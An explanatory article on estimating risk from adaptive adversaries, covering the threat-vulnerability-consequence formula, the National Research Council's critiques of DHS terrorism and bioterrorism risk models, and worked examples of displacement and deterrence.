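# Estimating risk from adversaries who adapt to defences

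## Risk estimates and what makes an adversary adaptive

Risk analysis estimates what may go wrong, how likely it is, and how much harm would follow. Its methods developed around floods, earthquakes, machinery and nuclear reactors. Unlike these hazards, burglars, fraudsters, terrorists, spies and people who misuse AI systems notice the precautions against them. They may respond to a new guard by picking another building, coming at night or giving up. Analysts disagree about how far numerical estimates can account for such responses.

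### Scenarios, likelihoods and losses

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition that much quantitative work still starts from. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answer takes the form of a list. Each line is a triplet made up of a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x that it would do, and the risk is the whole list:

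R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

An analyst can sort the lines by damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst line, to draw a curve showing the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion dollars and the certain loss of a thousand dollars have the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them alike.

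No such list is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick met this objection by adding a last line, "other", for every scenario that nobody has thought of. No scenario of this sort has happened yet, since it would otherwise have its own line. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, years without surprises therefore lower the probability of the "other" line. This reasoning suits turbines better than attackers, who may choose a method because nobody has listed it. Past years without surprises are then weaker evidence that future years will also be free of them.

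A full curve is often more than a budget meeting can use, and analysts commonly reduce it to a single expected loss, meaning the average over many imagined repetitions. For attacks the usual formula is:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success given attack) × loss

The three terms are called threat, vulnerability and consequence. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a monograph on how to compare the risks that American cities face, defines each as something measurable. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a particular target in a particular way during a set period, such as a city's football stadium with a radiological weapon within a year. A person poses a threat in this sense only if they have both intent and capability. Vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack does damage, and consequence is the average damage when it does. The product of the three is measured in deaths per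 year or, in the engineering version that TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* sets out, in euros per year.

For one target, one method and one type of damage, the formula follows from the rules of probability, as long as each term is conditional on the terms before it. Disputes concern how people fill it in, often with three numbers that they estimate separately and then expect not to change. Kaplan and Garrick's complaint that an average hides rare disasters also applies to the formula. RAND acknowledged this but kept the average, partly for simplicity and partly because estimates of extreme outcomes depend heavily on assumptions where there is little historical data.

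### The formula applied to a river

The formula works best for floods. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces what may be the formula's earliest use to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. The threat is the river's discharge, the volume of water that passes in a given time. Hydrologists estimate from past records how often it exceeds any given level. Vulnerability depends on how high the water stands at that discharge and whether the levee holds at that height. Consequence is the damage to property on the flood plain.

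As an invented example, suppose records indicate a 1 in 100 chance of a dangerous discharge each year, engineers estimate a 20 per cent chance that the levee would fail under it, and the resulting flood would do €50 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.2 × €50 million, or €100,000 a year. If the town strengthens the levee until its chance of failing is 5 per cent, the expected loss drops to €25,000, so the work is worth €75,000 a year. The 1 in 100 estimate still holds after the work because the levee doesn't affect the rain upstream.

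Every number in that sum is uncertain in two ways. Some years are wetter than others, and more study would not change that. Risk analysts call this randomness *aleatory* uncertainty. Hydrologists also do not know exactly how often big floods come, because a gauge record of 50 or 100 years provides little evidence about a flood that comes once in a thousand years. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and more or better data can reduce it. The table follows the National Research Council's breakdown of a flood estimate.

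| Term | What the analyst predicts | Randomness in the world | Routine gaps in knowledge | Deeper gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | River discharge | Chance each year of exceeding a given flow | Error in statistics fitted to flow records | Climate change and new development in the watershed |
| Vulnerability: water level | Height of the river at that flow | Spread of heights at the same flow | Error in the relation between flow and height | Shifts in the channel during extreme floods |
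| Vulnerability: levee | Whether the levee holds | Chance that it holds at that height | Condition of the soil under it | Quality of future maintenance |
| Consequence | Direct loss to buildings | Spread of losses for a flood of that extent | Imprecise records of past damage | More building on the plain once a levee protects it |

Hurricane Katrina exposed one of these gaps in New Orleans. The storm surge rose over some of the city's defences, but others collapsed at water levels below those they were designed for, because the soil under them was weaker than expected.

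Kaplan and Garrick drew much the same distinction, using "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of belief. If someone is about to toss an unfamiliar coin ten thousand times, the share of heads that will come up is a frequency, and their uncertainty about that share is a probability distribution over possible frequencies. On this view, a full statement of risk needs a family of curves, each with a level of confidence attached. In practice, analysts either put confidence bounds around a frequency or merge both uncertainties into one distribution. The bounds can be wide; the National Research Council reports that a factor of 3 to 10, or more, is not uncommon in mature risk assessments. Still, flood modellers can compare their predictions with decades of outcomes, which is a large part of why others trust them.

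The last cell of the table is odd because a levee lowers vulnerability but also raises consequence, by encouraging people to build behind it. The rise in consequence comes from householders responding to the levee, not from any response by the river.

### Event trees

When an outcome depends on several steps, analysts often draw an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Each branch has a probability that is conditional on the branches before it. Probabilistic risk assessment means breaking events into steps like this, giving each a probability and combining the results with losses.

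The *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010), the US Department of Homeland Security's dictionary of agreed terms, gives a small example. Someone attempts an attack on a guarded system. The guards fail to stop it with probability 0.1, and if they fail, security equipment fails to stop it with probability 0.3. The attack succeeds only if both fail, so an attempted attack has a 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 chance of success and a 0.97 chance of being stopped. If the chance that anyone attempts an attack is 0.05, the chance of a successful one is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015.

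The calculation is this short because it rests on two assumptions. DHS assumes that guards and equipment fail independently, but an attacker who has watched the site for a month might be able to break that independence by waiting for a night when both are weak. DHS also takes the 0.05 probability that someone will try from outside the tree. An engineer can improve the other two numbers by testing the equipment and drilling the guards, but nothing in the diagram helps to estimate this one.

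### What makes an adversary adaptive

DHS classes every risk from threats people cause intentionally as "adaptive", because people can change their behaviour in response to protective measures. It classes natural and technological hazards as "non-adaptive". This division is too coarse for estimating risk, because some deliberate attackers never adjust. Under a narrower definition, an adversary is adaptive towards a particular defence when it has aims, can observe something about the defence, and has alternatives.

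An adversary's aims give it a reason to choose one new plan over another. It need not observe much to adapt. A burglar sees an alarm box on a wall, a fraudster sees that a bank has declined a payment, and any attacker can learn from a failed attempt. A defence that stays wholly secret cannot change anyone's plans in advance, though it may change them after the first arrest. DHS lists four alternatives that attackers turn to when they meet an obstacle: they delay, choose another target, commit more resources, or change their method. Switching to another target, method, time or tool is called *displacement*. Attackers can also give up. When they do so because a defence makes the attack look too unlikely to succeed or not worth the resources and risk, the effect is called *deterrence*.

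A hazard does not meet these conditions merely by changing over time. Climate change can make a century of river records a poor guide to the next decade, and a hydrologist who ignores it will get the threat wrong, but the change would have come with or without the levee. A levee may push water onto the opposite bank, which looks like displacement, but an engineer can calculate where the water will go from hydraulics alone, without modelling any intent. Kaplan and Garrick wrote risk as hazard divided by safeguards, and illustrated it with an ocean that is very dangerous to cross in a rowboat and much less so in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. The division makes sense because the choice of vessel does not change the ocean.

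An adversary who acts with intent but never adjusts to the defence is not adaptive either. Kaplan and Garrick use a case in Los Angeles, in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox, to show that risk depends on what the observer knows. The man would have said that reaching into the mailbox was perfectly safe. The culprits had an aim, but if they had left the snake and never come back, nothing the man did afterwards, such as wearing thick gloves, would have changed what they did. From then on, an analyst could treat the snake as an ordinary hazard. The remaining uncertainty is epistemic, because the man does not know about a plan that other people have already carried out. Much of a defender's uncertainty about attackers is of this kind.

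The conditions come in degrees. A lone attacker may have a grudge against one official and no interest in anyone else. A guard at the official's office will not divert this attacker to a colleague, so the threat to the colleague need not change. But the attacker can still go to the official's home, wait for another day, find another weapon or give up, so the threat at the office does depend on the guard. Capability matters as well as intent, since a person with few skills and little money has fewer ways round an obstacle. An attacker with one weapon, one possible date and no thought of turning back would have no alternatives, and so would not meet the definition of adaptive despite being deliberate and dangerous.

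A fraud ring is an almost perfect example of an adaptive adversary. It wants money and need not care whose. Attempts cost little, the ring can learn about a bank's controls from each declined payment, and it can switch to another bank or another method. Frequent attempts also give the bank a long record of fraud, which analysts of terrorism mostly lack. But that record covers fraud under the old controls, so it may mislead as soon as the bank changes them.

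Like the lone attacker, an intelligence service may want a particular secret that only one organisation holds. But it has the staff and patience to try many methods, wait for years or recruit an insider, and it may know the defences better than their owners suspect. Its successes can also go unnoticed, so the defender undercounts past attacks. States can still be partly predictable. The National Research Council observed that most states write down their military doctrine and rehearse it over long periods, so outsiders can often learn it, while the doctrines of terrorist groups vary more and are harder to discern. This comparison concerns armed forces and applies only partly to spies, but it illustrates the difference between how readily an adversary adapts and how hard its adaptations are to predict.

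### A threat that depends on the defence

*Danger Zone*, the Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than 60 articles and reports, finds that work on terrorism still mostly treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. It notes that statistical decision theory attaches risk to an action rather than a location, whereas the usual probabilistic assessment leaves out the defender's actions. Leaving them out does little harm when the hazard is a river. To value a levee, an analyst estimates the risk without it and subtracts the risk with it. DHS warns that the "without" estimate is a poor approximation for crime and terrorism, because the analyst imagines the countermeasures gone but not how adversaries would respond to their absence.

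Writing d for the defence makes the dependence visible:

Risk(d) = P(attack given d) × P(success given attack and d) × loss

Suppose that the site in the DHS example buys better equipment, which fails one time in ten where the old equipment failed three times in ten. If the chance of an attempt stays at 0.05, the chance of a successful attack falls from 0.0015 to 0.0005. If would-be attackers notice the equipment and half of them give up, it falls to 0.00025. If they all turn to a side entrance with the same guards and the old equipment, it stays at 0.0015, and the purchase has not reduced the risk. An analyst who uses a *fixed attack probability*, keeping the chance of an attempt at 0.05 throughout, and who overlooks the side entrance will report 0.0005 in all three cases. The National Research Council judged the plain product inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, partly because of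 such feedback, in which the first term of the formula depends on what the defender does to the second.

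## Why threat, vulnerability and consequence cannot simply be multiplied

By 2008, US officials were multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence to compare sites that terrorists might attack. *How Vulnerable Are We?* (ASIS International, 2008), an article for security managers, describes one such method, which the Institute for Defense Analyses developed and the Department of Homeland Security used in its assessments. At Congress's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the department's approach to risk, examining six of its models and processes. In its 2010 report, the committee rejected multiplying the three terms to estimate terrorism risk, but the formula is still in use. *New risk assessment model* (Riedman, 2026) calls it standard across security and emergency management, though this is one practitioner's view in a newsletter.

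### How the terms depend on one another

The National Research Council argues that threat, the chance of an attack, depends on vulnerability and consequence, because an intelligent adversary looks for places where an attack is likely to succeed and would do a lot of damage. Strengthening a place therefore changes the chance that it will be attacked. Analysts who estimate threat, vulnerability and consequence separately and multiply the results are treating them as independent, so they will usually misstate the risk.

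Vulnerability and consequence also depend on how much effort each side makes, not just on the building. An attacker who expects strong defences may bring more people or a bigger bomb. Nuclear engineers had noticed the underlying problem decades earlier. The National Research Council quotes a 1976 warning by Rasmussen about WASH-1400, a well-known study of reactor accidents. The study assumed that failures are basically random, which Rasmussen thought plainly invalid for deliberate human action.

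A small invented example shows how large the error can be. A warehouse is short of guards every second week. Break-ins succeed 90 per cent of the time in those weeks and 10 per cent of the time in the others, which averages out at 50 per cent. Burglars who watch the warehouse try only in the short-staffed weeks, with a 2 per cent chance of an attempt in each, so the average is 1 per cent a week. Multiplying the averages gives a weekly chance of a successful break-in of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.009, almost twice as high. The general rule is:

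average of (T × V) = (average T × average V) + covariance of T and V

The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is zero if attempts are equally common in weak and strong weeks. Here it is 0.004 because the burglars choose the weak weeks. The product of the averages leaves this covariance out.

Threat and vulnerability can rise together even when a lone attacker is fixed on one official, because the attacker may wait for a day when the guard is away. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who judges the chance of success each day and acts only when it reaches some level p. A patient attacker sets p close to 1, and so waits longer but fails less often than an impatient one. The "probability of success given attack" thus depends partly on the attacker's patience, which the formula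 omits.

### Two targets and one new defence

Dependence matters most when someone uses the formula to value a defence. Take another invented example, in which there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone attacks one of two targets. A successful attack would cost 1,000 units at target A and 600 at target B. Analysts think an attacker would choose A with a probability of 80 per cent and B with a probability of 20 per cent, and that an attack on either would succeed half the time. The expected yearly loss is:

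0.1 × (0.8 × 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 600) = 46

The defender then improves security at A until only 10 per cent of attacks there succeed. If the analysts leave their attack probabilities as they were, the expected loss becomes:

0.1 × (0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 600) = 14

The work seems to save 32 units a year. But attackers who notice it have a reason to switch to B, since an attempt on A would now do 100 units of damage on average, while an attempt on B would still do 300. If they all switch, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 600 = 30 units a year, and the true saving is 16, half of what the analysts estimated.

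Attackers may also give up. If 60 per cent of them do and the rest move to B, the yearly chance of an attack drops to 4 per cent and the expected loss drops to 0.04 × 0.5 × 600 = 12. The saving is then 34, slightly more than the analysts estimated.

| What attackers do after the work at A | Expected yearly loss | Saving from the work |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before (fixed attack probabilities) | 14 | 32 |
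| All move to B | 30 | 16 |
| 53 per cent give up, the rest move to B | 14 | 32 |
| 60 per cent give up, the rest move to B | 12 | 34 |

If a share g of the attackers gives up and the rest move to B, the loss is 30 × (1 − g). The two errors cancel when g is about 53 per cent, which makes the loss 14. Even then the analysts are right only about the total. They expect 8 units of loss at A and 6 at B, but all 14 fall on B, where nobody has improved the defences.

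According to the National Research Council, analyses that ignore attackers' ability to switch targets or methods tend to overstate what a defence achieves, and those that ignore deterrence tend to understate it. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a safety margin cannot correct for them unless the analyst knows which is larger. If the work at A cost 20 units a year, an analyst using the fixed probabilities would favour it, but it would lose money if every attacker moved to B.

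### What the committee accepted and what it rejected

The National Research Council called Risk = f(T,V,C) a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk into its parts. The f means only that risk is some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. It doesn't specify how to combine them. The committee judged the product, T × V × C, "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism because the terms are not usually independent there and feedbacks exist between them. It did not raise this objection for natural hazards, where it found the Department of Homeland Security's models close to the state of the art.

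The committee acknowledged that analysts could in principle still estimate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, if they used conditional probability distributions that capture how the three terms depend on one another. But choices that affect one term also influence the others, and the committee said these feedbacks "cannot be represented so simply".

In the two-target example, once every attacker has moved to B, multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence gives the correct risk, 0.1 × 0.5 × 600 = 30. The mistake was to keep using the attack probabilities from before the work at A. New probabilities correct the result for that one defence, but the defender may want to compare many. If the defender can either strengthen or leave alone each of ten sites, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and attackers might respond differently to each. To estimate the attack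 probabilities for each combination before multiplying, an analyst needs some account of how attackers choose.

The National Research Council found that none of the DHS methods it examined, apart from those for natural disasters, was "yet adequate" to support the department's decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. It did not rule out quantifying terrorism risk, and its recommendations included better documentation, outside review and different models. It acknowledged that specialists disagreed about traditional probabilistic methods. Some saw a place for them, with caveats, for instance where an attack scenario is narrow enough for a probability to be reasonable. Others wanted game theory to replace them altogether for intentional threats.

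### Bad advice on rankings and budgets

Organisations often use the formula to rank sites and then spend money on those at the top. The committee drew on the work of the risk analyst Tony Cox, who had argued that this practice can mislead them. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) first discusses examples from RAMCAP, a framework that DHS used for protecting infrastructure, and then faults in the formula itself. RAMCAP remained in use after the criticism. White, Burkhart and colleagues later built a model on a version in the AWWA J100-10 standard, which scales down the consequences of an event using probabilities for threat, vulnerability and other factors.

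Cox's first complaint was that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) later summarised his point that ignoring these correlations can reverse the formula's rankings. The warehouse example shows how if we add a second warehouse, which holds equally valuable goods and has the same number of guards every week. Each week there is a 1 per cent chance that burglars attempt a break-in there, and attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, so the weekly chance of a successful break-in is 0.006. The formula gives 0.005 for the first warehouse and so ranks the second as riskier, but the true figure for the first is 0.009. A manager who relied on the formula and could fund only one improvement would therefore spend the money on the wrong building.

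Cox also objected that risks estimated with the formula are not additive, so the risk to a group of assets need not equal the sum of their separate scores. This can happen when the consequences of losing one asset depend on whether another is also lost. If either of two power lines into a city could carry the whole load, losing one would do little harm, so each would get a low score, yet an attacker who cut both would black out the city. The National Research Council made the related point that the consequences of an attack on modern infrastructure depend in complicated ways on which combination of components it disables.

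Even a correct ranking would not show how to spend a budget, because a score measures the risk at a site, not how much of that risk a given sum would remove. There may be no affordable way to make the riskiest site safer. Cox concluded that risk scores could not guide the best allocation of defensive resources. He added that the numbers are partly subjective, since people may understand "threat" or "vulnerability" differently.

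Brown and Cox work through a budget decision that goes wrong for another reason. Attackers can carry out one of two plans. The easier plan has a 60 per cent chance of success and the harder one 30 per cent. Without any defence, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan, reducing its death toll to 100,000, or split the budget and reduce both tolls to 200,000. A conventional calculation predicts that attackers will choose the easier plan. If they do, defending against it alone saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

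Now suppose that the attackers can find out in advance whether the easier plan would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that they learn it would and go ahead. Otherwise they switch to the harder plan, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Concentrating on the easier plan still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget now saves:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defences and the initial odds of success are the same as before, but splitting is now the better choice because of what the attackers can learn. If their research could tell them little, concentrating on the easier plan would still be best, as Brown and Cox acknowledge.

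The examples are deliberately simple. One counterexample refutes the claim that the formula always ranks risks correctly, but it cannot show how often real rankings are wrong or by how much. The size of the error depends on how strongly attackers respond, which has to be determined from evidence. Cox preferred a model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly.

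### How DHS filled in the formula

Some risk calculations at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not estimate all three factors. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of DHS, awarded more than $7 billion in homeland security grants in 2008, and programmes covering over half of its grant money used some form of risk analysis. Congress had required FEMA to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The National Research Council found that FEMA had set vulnerability to 1.0 for every applicant, which in effect removed it from the equation. FEMA did not have enough staff to assess each applicant's vulnerability, or enough time under the schedule Congress had set.

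In most of the grant programmes, threat accounted for 20 per cent of the risk score and consequence for 80 per cent. For some programmes that also covered other hazards, FEMA changed the weights to 10 and 90 per cent, so that priorities would depend less on assumptions about terrorism. Population dominated the consequence term, and the committee concluded that the formula roughly used population as a stand-in for risk. Because vulnerability was fixed at 1, the score could not directly reflect improvements in a city's protection, let alone the possibility that attackers might go elsewhere as a result.

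The committee thought FEMA ran the grant programmes reasonably well given the political and practical constraints, and FEMA staff said that grant recipients found the approximation relatively acceptable. The committee asked FEMA to say openly that population density was the main factor and to have outside experts check the formulas.

The committee was harsher about false precision. In work on infrastructure protection, experts scored security features, giving a high metal fence with barbed wire 71 points and a six-foot wooden fence 13. Nobody from DHS could tell the committee whether the ratio between those scores meant anything for vulnerability. Analysts weighted and averaged such scores into a "Regional Vulnerability Index" for a whole area. In a demonstration with made-up data for part of downtown Chicago, the index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after improvements, which the presenters called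 a 31.06 per cent decrease in vulnerability.

The 31.06 per cent change was in the index, which rises as protection improves, despite its name. The committee could not tell whether this meant that expected losses would fall by 31 per cent or by some other amount, or how threat and consequence entered the calculation, if they did at all. It added that if the index were accurate only to within 20 per cent, the first figure could as easily be 63 and the second 55, which would reverse the result.

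Another tool, Terrorism Risk Assessment and Management (TRAM), did try to represent attackers' preferences. Experts scored each site from 1 to 5 on things that terrorists might value, such as casualties or symbolic importance, and weighted the scores. They then multiplied the total by a figure for deterrence, based on features such as how secure the site looked. In principle, a visible new defence could therefore change the estimate of threat. The committee doubted that experts could reliably supply so many numbers from so little experience. The contractors said they had checked whether the tool's results struck experts as counterintuitive, and adjusted the tool if they did. This check can catch obvious mistakes, but it also moves the results towards what the experts already believe.

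TRAM satisfied its first client, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. In one project, a computer simulation showed that a bomb could damage one of the authority's assets more than the authority's engineers had judged. The TRAM team then estimated how much risk various combinations of reinforcement and physical security would remove, and the authority's leaders chose one that fitted their budget. The project started from a single kind of attack on a single asset, and its most useful finding came from engineering and did not depend on predicting which target an attacker would choose.

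Attack probabilities caused more problems in DHS's bioterrorism model. In 2008, a separate Research Council review advised DHS not to use the model for decisions until it had corrected the faults. The 2010 committee thought DHS's planned changes were too small, partly because the model would still use estimated probabilities to represent intelligent adversaries.

### Models that respond, and no single index

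The National Research Council recommended that DHS consider alternatives to assigning fixed probabilities to the decisions of intelligent adversaries. It named attacker-defender scenarios and models based on game theory, which treat each side's choice as a response to the other's. It also named Bayesian methods, which revise the probability of an attack as analysts observe conditions and behaviour. DHS had generally not applied such methods, although researchers had already proposed some. For example, *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) set out a framework in which the likelihood of a threat changes with investments in security.

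The committee acknowledged that fully game-theoretic models could not yet handle problems of realistic complexity, and that the assumptions in attacker-defender models were open to question. It suggested that, until better methods were available, analysts could allow for attackers' responses by judgement or by repeating the analysis with those responses included. In the two-target example, an analyst would ask where the attackers deterred from A might go and recalculate the loss before reporting a saving. The answer might still be a guess, but readers would be able to see and challenge it.

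In its other main recommendation on method, the National Research Council committee advised DHS not to attempt an integrated assessment of everything in its remit "at this time". It concluded that no single meaningful indicator could combine the risks of terrorist attacks and natural disasters. DHS had been working towards analyses that would let it compare all the risks it faced, and the idea had academic support. *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis* (Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy, 2007) had derived a general formula for both natural and human-caused hazards that resembles the familiar product.

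One of the committee's reasons for not combining terrorism with risks such as flooding in a single index was that adversaries adapt. The chance of a successful attack changes as attackers learn or revise their goals, whereas flood estimates can draw on decades of records. A single index would present both estimates as if they were equally well founded. The social effects of terrorism are also hard to measure, and analysts assess the two kinds of risk by different methods. Banks can add up unlike risks because they have a common measure, the capital they would need to survive severe losses, but the committee knew of no equivalent for DHS. It preferred comparative analysis, in which officials look at different risks together but leave each in its own units.

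The committee was more optimistic about using a single model to compare ways of reducing risk. A city deciding whether to hire more epidemiologists can count their benefits in a flu pandemic as well as in a biological attack, so the case for hiring them may be strong even if nobody can say how likely an attack is.

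## Whether an attacker's choice can be given a probability

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a computer model intended to guide federal spending on biodefence. The model ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of deliberate release. This required a probability for each choice the attackers might make, which DHS obtained from experts. A National Research Council committee, not the one that wrote the 2010 report, reviewed the model at the department's request and objected to this use of expert judgement. The dispute lasted until 2011, first in official documents and then in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

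### The 2006 assessment

DHS's contractor, Battelle, took its method from studies of accidents at nuclear power plants. It built an event tree in which a type of group decides to attack, picks a target and an agent, acquires and prepares the agent, and may be stopped along the way. Ezell, Bennett and co-authors, who defended the approach in 2010, counted 16 events and 74 branches in the tree. Battelle's briefing, which DHS (2008) attached to its reply to the committee, lists 17 events. Each complete path through the tree was one scenario, and a single agent could have more than 35 million scenarios.

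Some of the model's branches concerned matters such as whether a monitoring system would detect a release, and others were decisions by the attackers. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies committee's final report, notes that the model treated both as random events with probabilities.

To estimate which targets attackers would choose, Battelle compared types of target in pairs, considering features such as the likely scale of harm and political symbolism. To estimate which agent they would choose, it combined intelligence experts' rough ranking, based mainly on familiarity, with its own assessment of how lethal, stable and easy to acquire each agent was. It gave the experts' ranking somewhat more weight.

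Experts found it hard to state probabilities one branch at a time, so for the 2008 edition Battelle designed a tool that accepted relative judgements. Suppose an expert thinks that the second, third and fourth of four options are 25, 50 and 75 per cent less likely than the first. The tool turns these judgements into probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the experts were unsure of their figures, the model used a range for each probability and repeated the whole calculation 500 times with different values from those ranges.

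The model multiplied the probability pᵢ of each scenario by its consequences Cᵢ, such as the number of deaths, and added up the results for each agent:

Risk from an agent = Σ pᵢ × Cᵢ

### Inputs and outputs

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) listed faults in the department's assessment that ranged from mathematical mistakes to needless complexity. Its most disputed criticism was that, for problems as complex as this one, the chance of an adversary making a particular choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

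Attack probabilities supplied by experts are fixed inputs. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against an agent, the estimated probability that attackers would choose that agent stays the same until someone asks the experts again. A model that calculates the probability from attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities can revise it as soon as an analyst adds the vaccine to the model. The committee described three models that would work this way.

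The committee considered whether another way of handling uncertainty would be better, and concluded that probability theory was suitable. It also accepted that experts could assess attackers' decisions if they took into account everything those decisions depend on, but called this "a daunting task". It proposed using its models in addition to event trees.

Those models would also need expert judgement. DHS (2008), in a technical review of the committee's draft, pointed out that analysts would have to estimate how much harm attackers *believed* each option would do, and that nobody had such data. If the choice is an output of the model, analysts therefore have to guess the attackers' aims and beliefs instead. The advantage is that aims may stay the same when a defence changes, whereas choices often change.

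The committee also claimed that the assessment had set the probabilities of terrorists' decisions independently of the consequences, and the National Academies kept this claim in the published report. DHS called it incorrect. Battelle's briefing partly supports DHS, since lethality affected the choice of agent and the scale of harm affected the choice of target. But these were judgements made beforehand, and the deaths the model then calculated did not change the attackers' choices. A vaccine that made an agent far less deadly would therefore not by itself have made attackers in the model less likely to choose it.

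### Small probabilities and September 11

In the journal commentary *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) imagined applying the method to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using planes as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, they argued, so the risk would have seemed insignificant.

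This is true of one scenario described in fine detail, but almost any scenario becomes improbable if the description is detailed enough. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a major attack, which would kill 3,000 people and could take any of 1,000 equally likely forms. Any one form has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, so its expected toll is 0.3 deaths a year, which looks negligible. The total over all 1,000 forms is 300 deaths a year. Dividing each form into ten equally likely, more specific ones would make each figure ten times smaller but leave the total at 300. The DHS assessment ranked agents by totals of this kind, so multiplying small probabilities did not in itself make the threat look small.

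Parnell and colleagues also raised a stronger objection, that terrorists select the best agent and target they can, given the constraints they perceive. Suppose one of the 1,000 forms of attack would kill 3,000 people and the other 999 would kill 3 each. If all are equally likely, an attack kills about 6 people on average, and the expected toll is 0.6 deaths a year. If the attackers can identify the deadliest form and choose it, the expected toll is 300 deaths a year. The first estimate is too low because it spreads the probability over options that a capable attacker would reject.

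Battelle's tree spread probability in this way, allowing attackers to make poor choices that had a high chance of failing. Whether this was a mistake depends on how well attackers can tell good options from bad ones. DHS doubted that attackers could reliably tell them apart for biological weapons, since even the government's own models could not always predict the consequences of an attack.

### Probability as the analyst's belief

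To answer the committee, DHS commissioned a technical note from Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a research centre on the risk of terrorism. They developed their argument with three co-authors in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Steven Bennett, one of the co-authors, had managed the bioterrorism assessment at DHS, and Gerald Brown, who later answered them with Tony Cox, had served on the committee.

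They base their defence on Kaplan and Garrick's view that a probability is a degree of belief, which depends on what the analyst knows. A driver approaching a junction knows which way she will turn. The driver behind her doesn't, but can still reasonably think a left turn more likely than a right. Similarly, analysts can assign a probability to a terrorist's decision even if the terrorist has already made it. Parnell and colleagues had objected that the September 11 attackers did not assign probabilities to their own choices, but on this view the attackers did not need to.

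Ezell and his co-authors added that every probability is conditional on current knowledge. They saw no fundamental difference in this respect between judging a terrorist attack and judging a flood or a failed valve. They accepted that attack probabilities depend on defences. In the technical note, which DHS attached to its reply, Ezell and von Winterfeldt proposed assessing the probabilities under existing defences first, then reassessing them whenever someone considers a new defence. Their example was equipment to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles. They expected it to deter attackers strongly, so an analyst estimating its value would need to lower the probability of a missile attack.

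They thought relative judgements were easier to make than absolute ones. It may be hard to say how likely a group is to attack with radioactive material in the next ten years, but many people would agree that such an attack is more likely than one with a nuclear bomb, which is much harder to carry out.

Stating a probability as a number can also reveal disagreement that would go unnoticed in words. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In a 1951 intelligence estimate, his colleagues had agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When Kent asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. The example is a good argument for stating beliefs as numbers, though it does not show that the numbers will be accurate, even when everyone agrees on them.

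DHS also asked Ezell and von Winterfeldt to poll seven prominent risk and decision analysts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk analysis and event trees were useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about relying on these methods exclusively and wanted to supplement them with others. The poll shows that the committee did not speak for the whole field. However, the experts were not necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment and answered only about the methods in general, so their answers do not establish that the assessment was sound.

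Ezell and his co-authors conceded much of the committee's point when they accepted that a new defence requires new probabilities. Part of the remaining problem was the practical difficulty of obtaining those probabilities for many possible defences. Asking experts again is manageable for one decision about airliners, but much harder for the bioterrorism model, which used more than 3,000 probability distributions for a single agent, although only some of these concerned attackers' decisions.

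### What attackers know and analysts do not

Brown and Cox had a deeper objection, which was that analysts base their probabilities on their own knowledge rather than on the knowledge that guides attackers. Even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can therefore give bad advice. Brown and Cox illustrated this with made-up records of two types of attack, A and B. The defender sees only the totals, while the attackers also know which operations they gave to elite members and which to ordinary ones.

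| Who attacked | Successes, type A | Successes, type B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers (what the defender sees) | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
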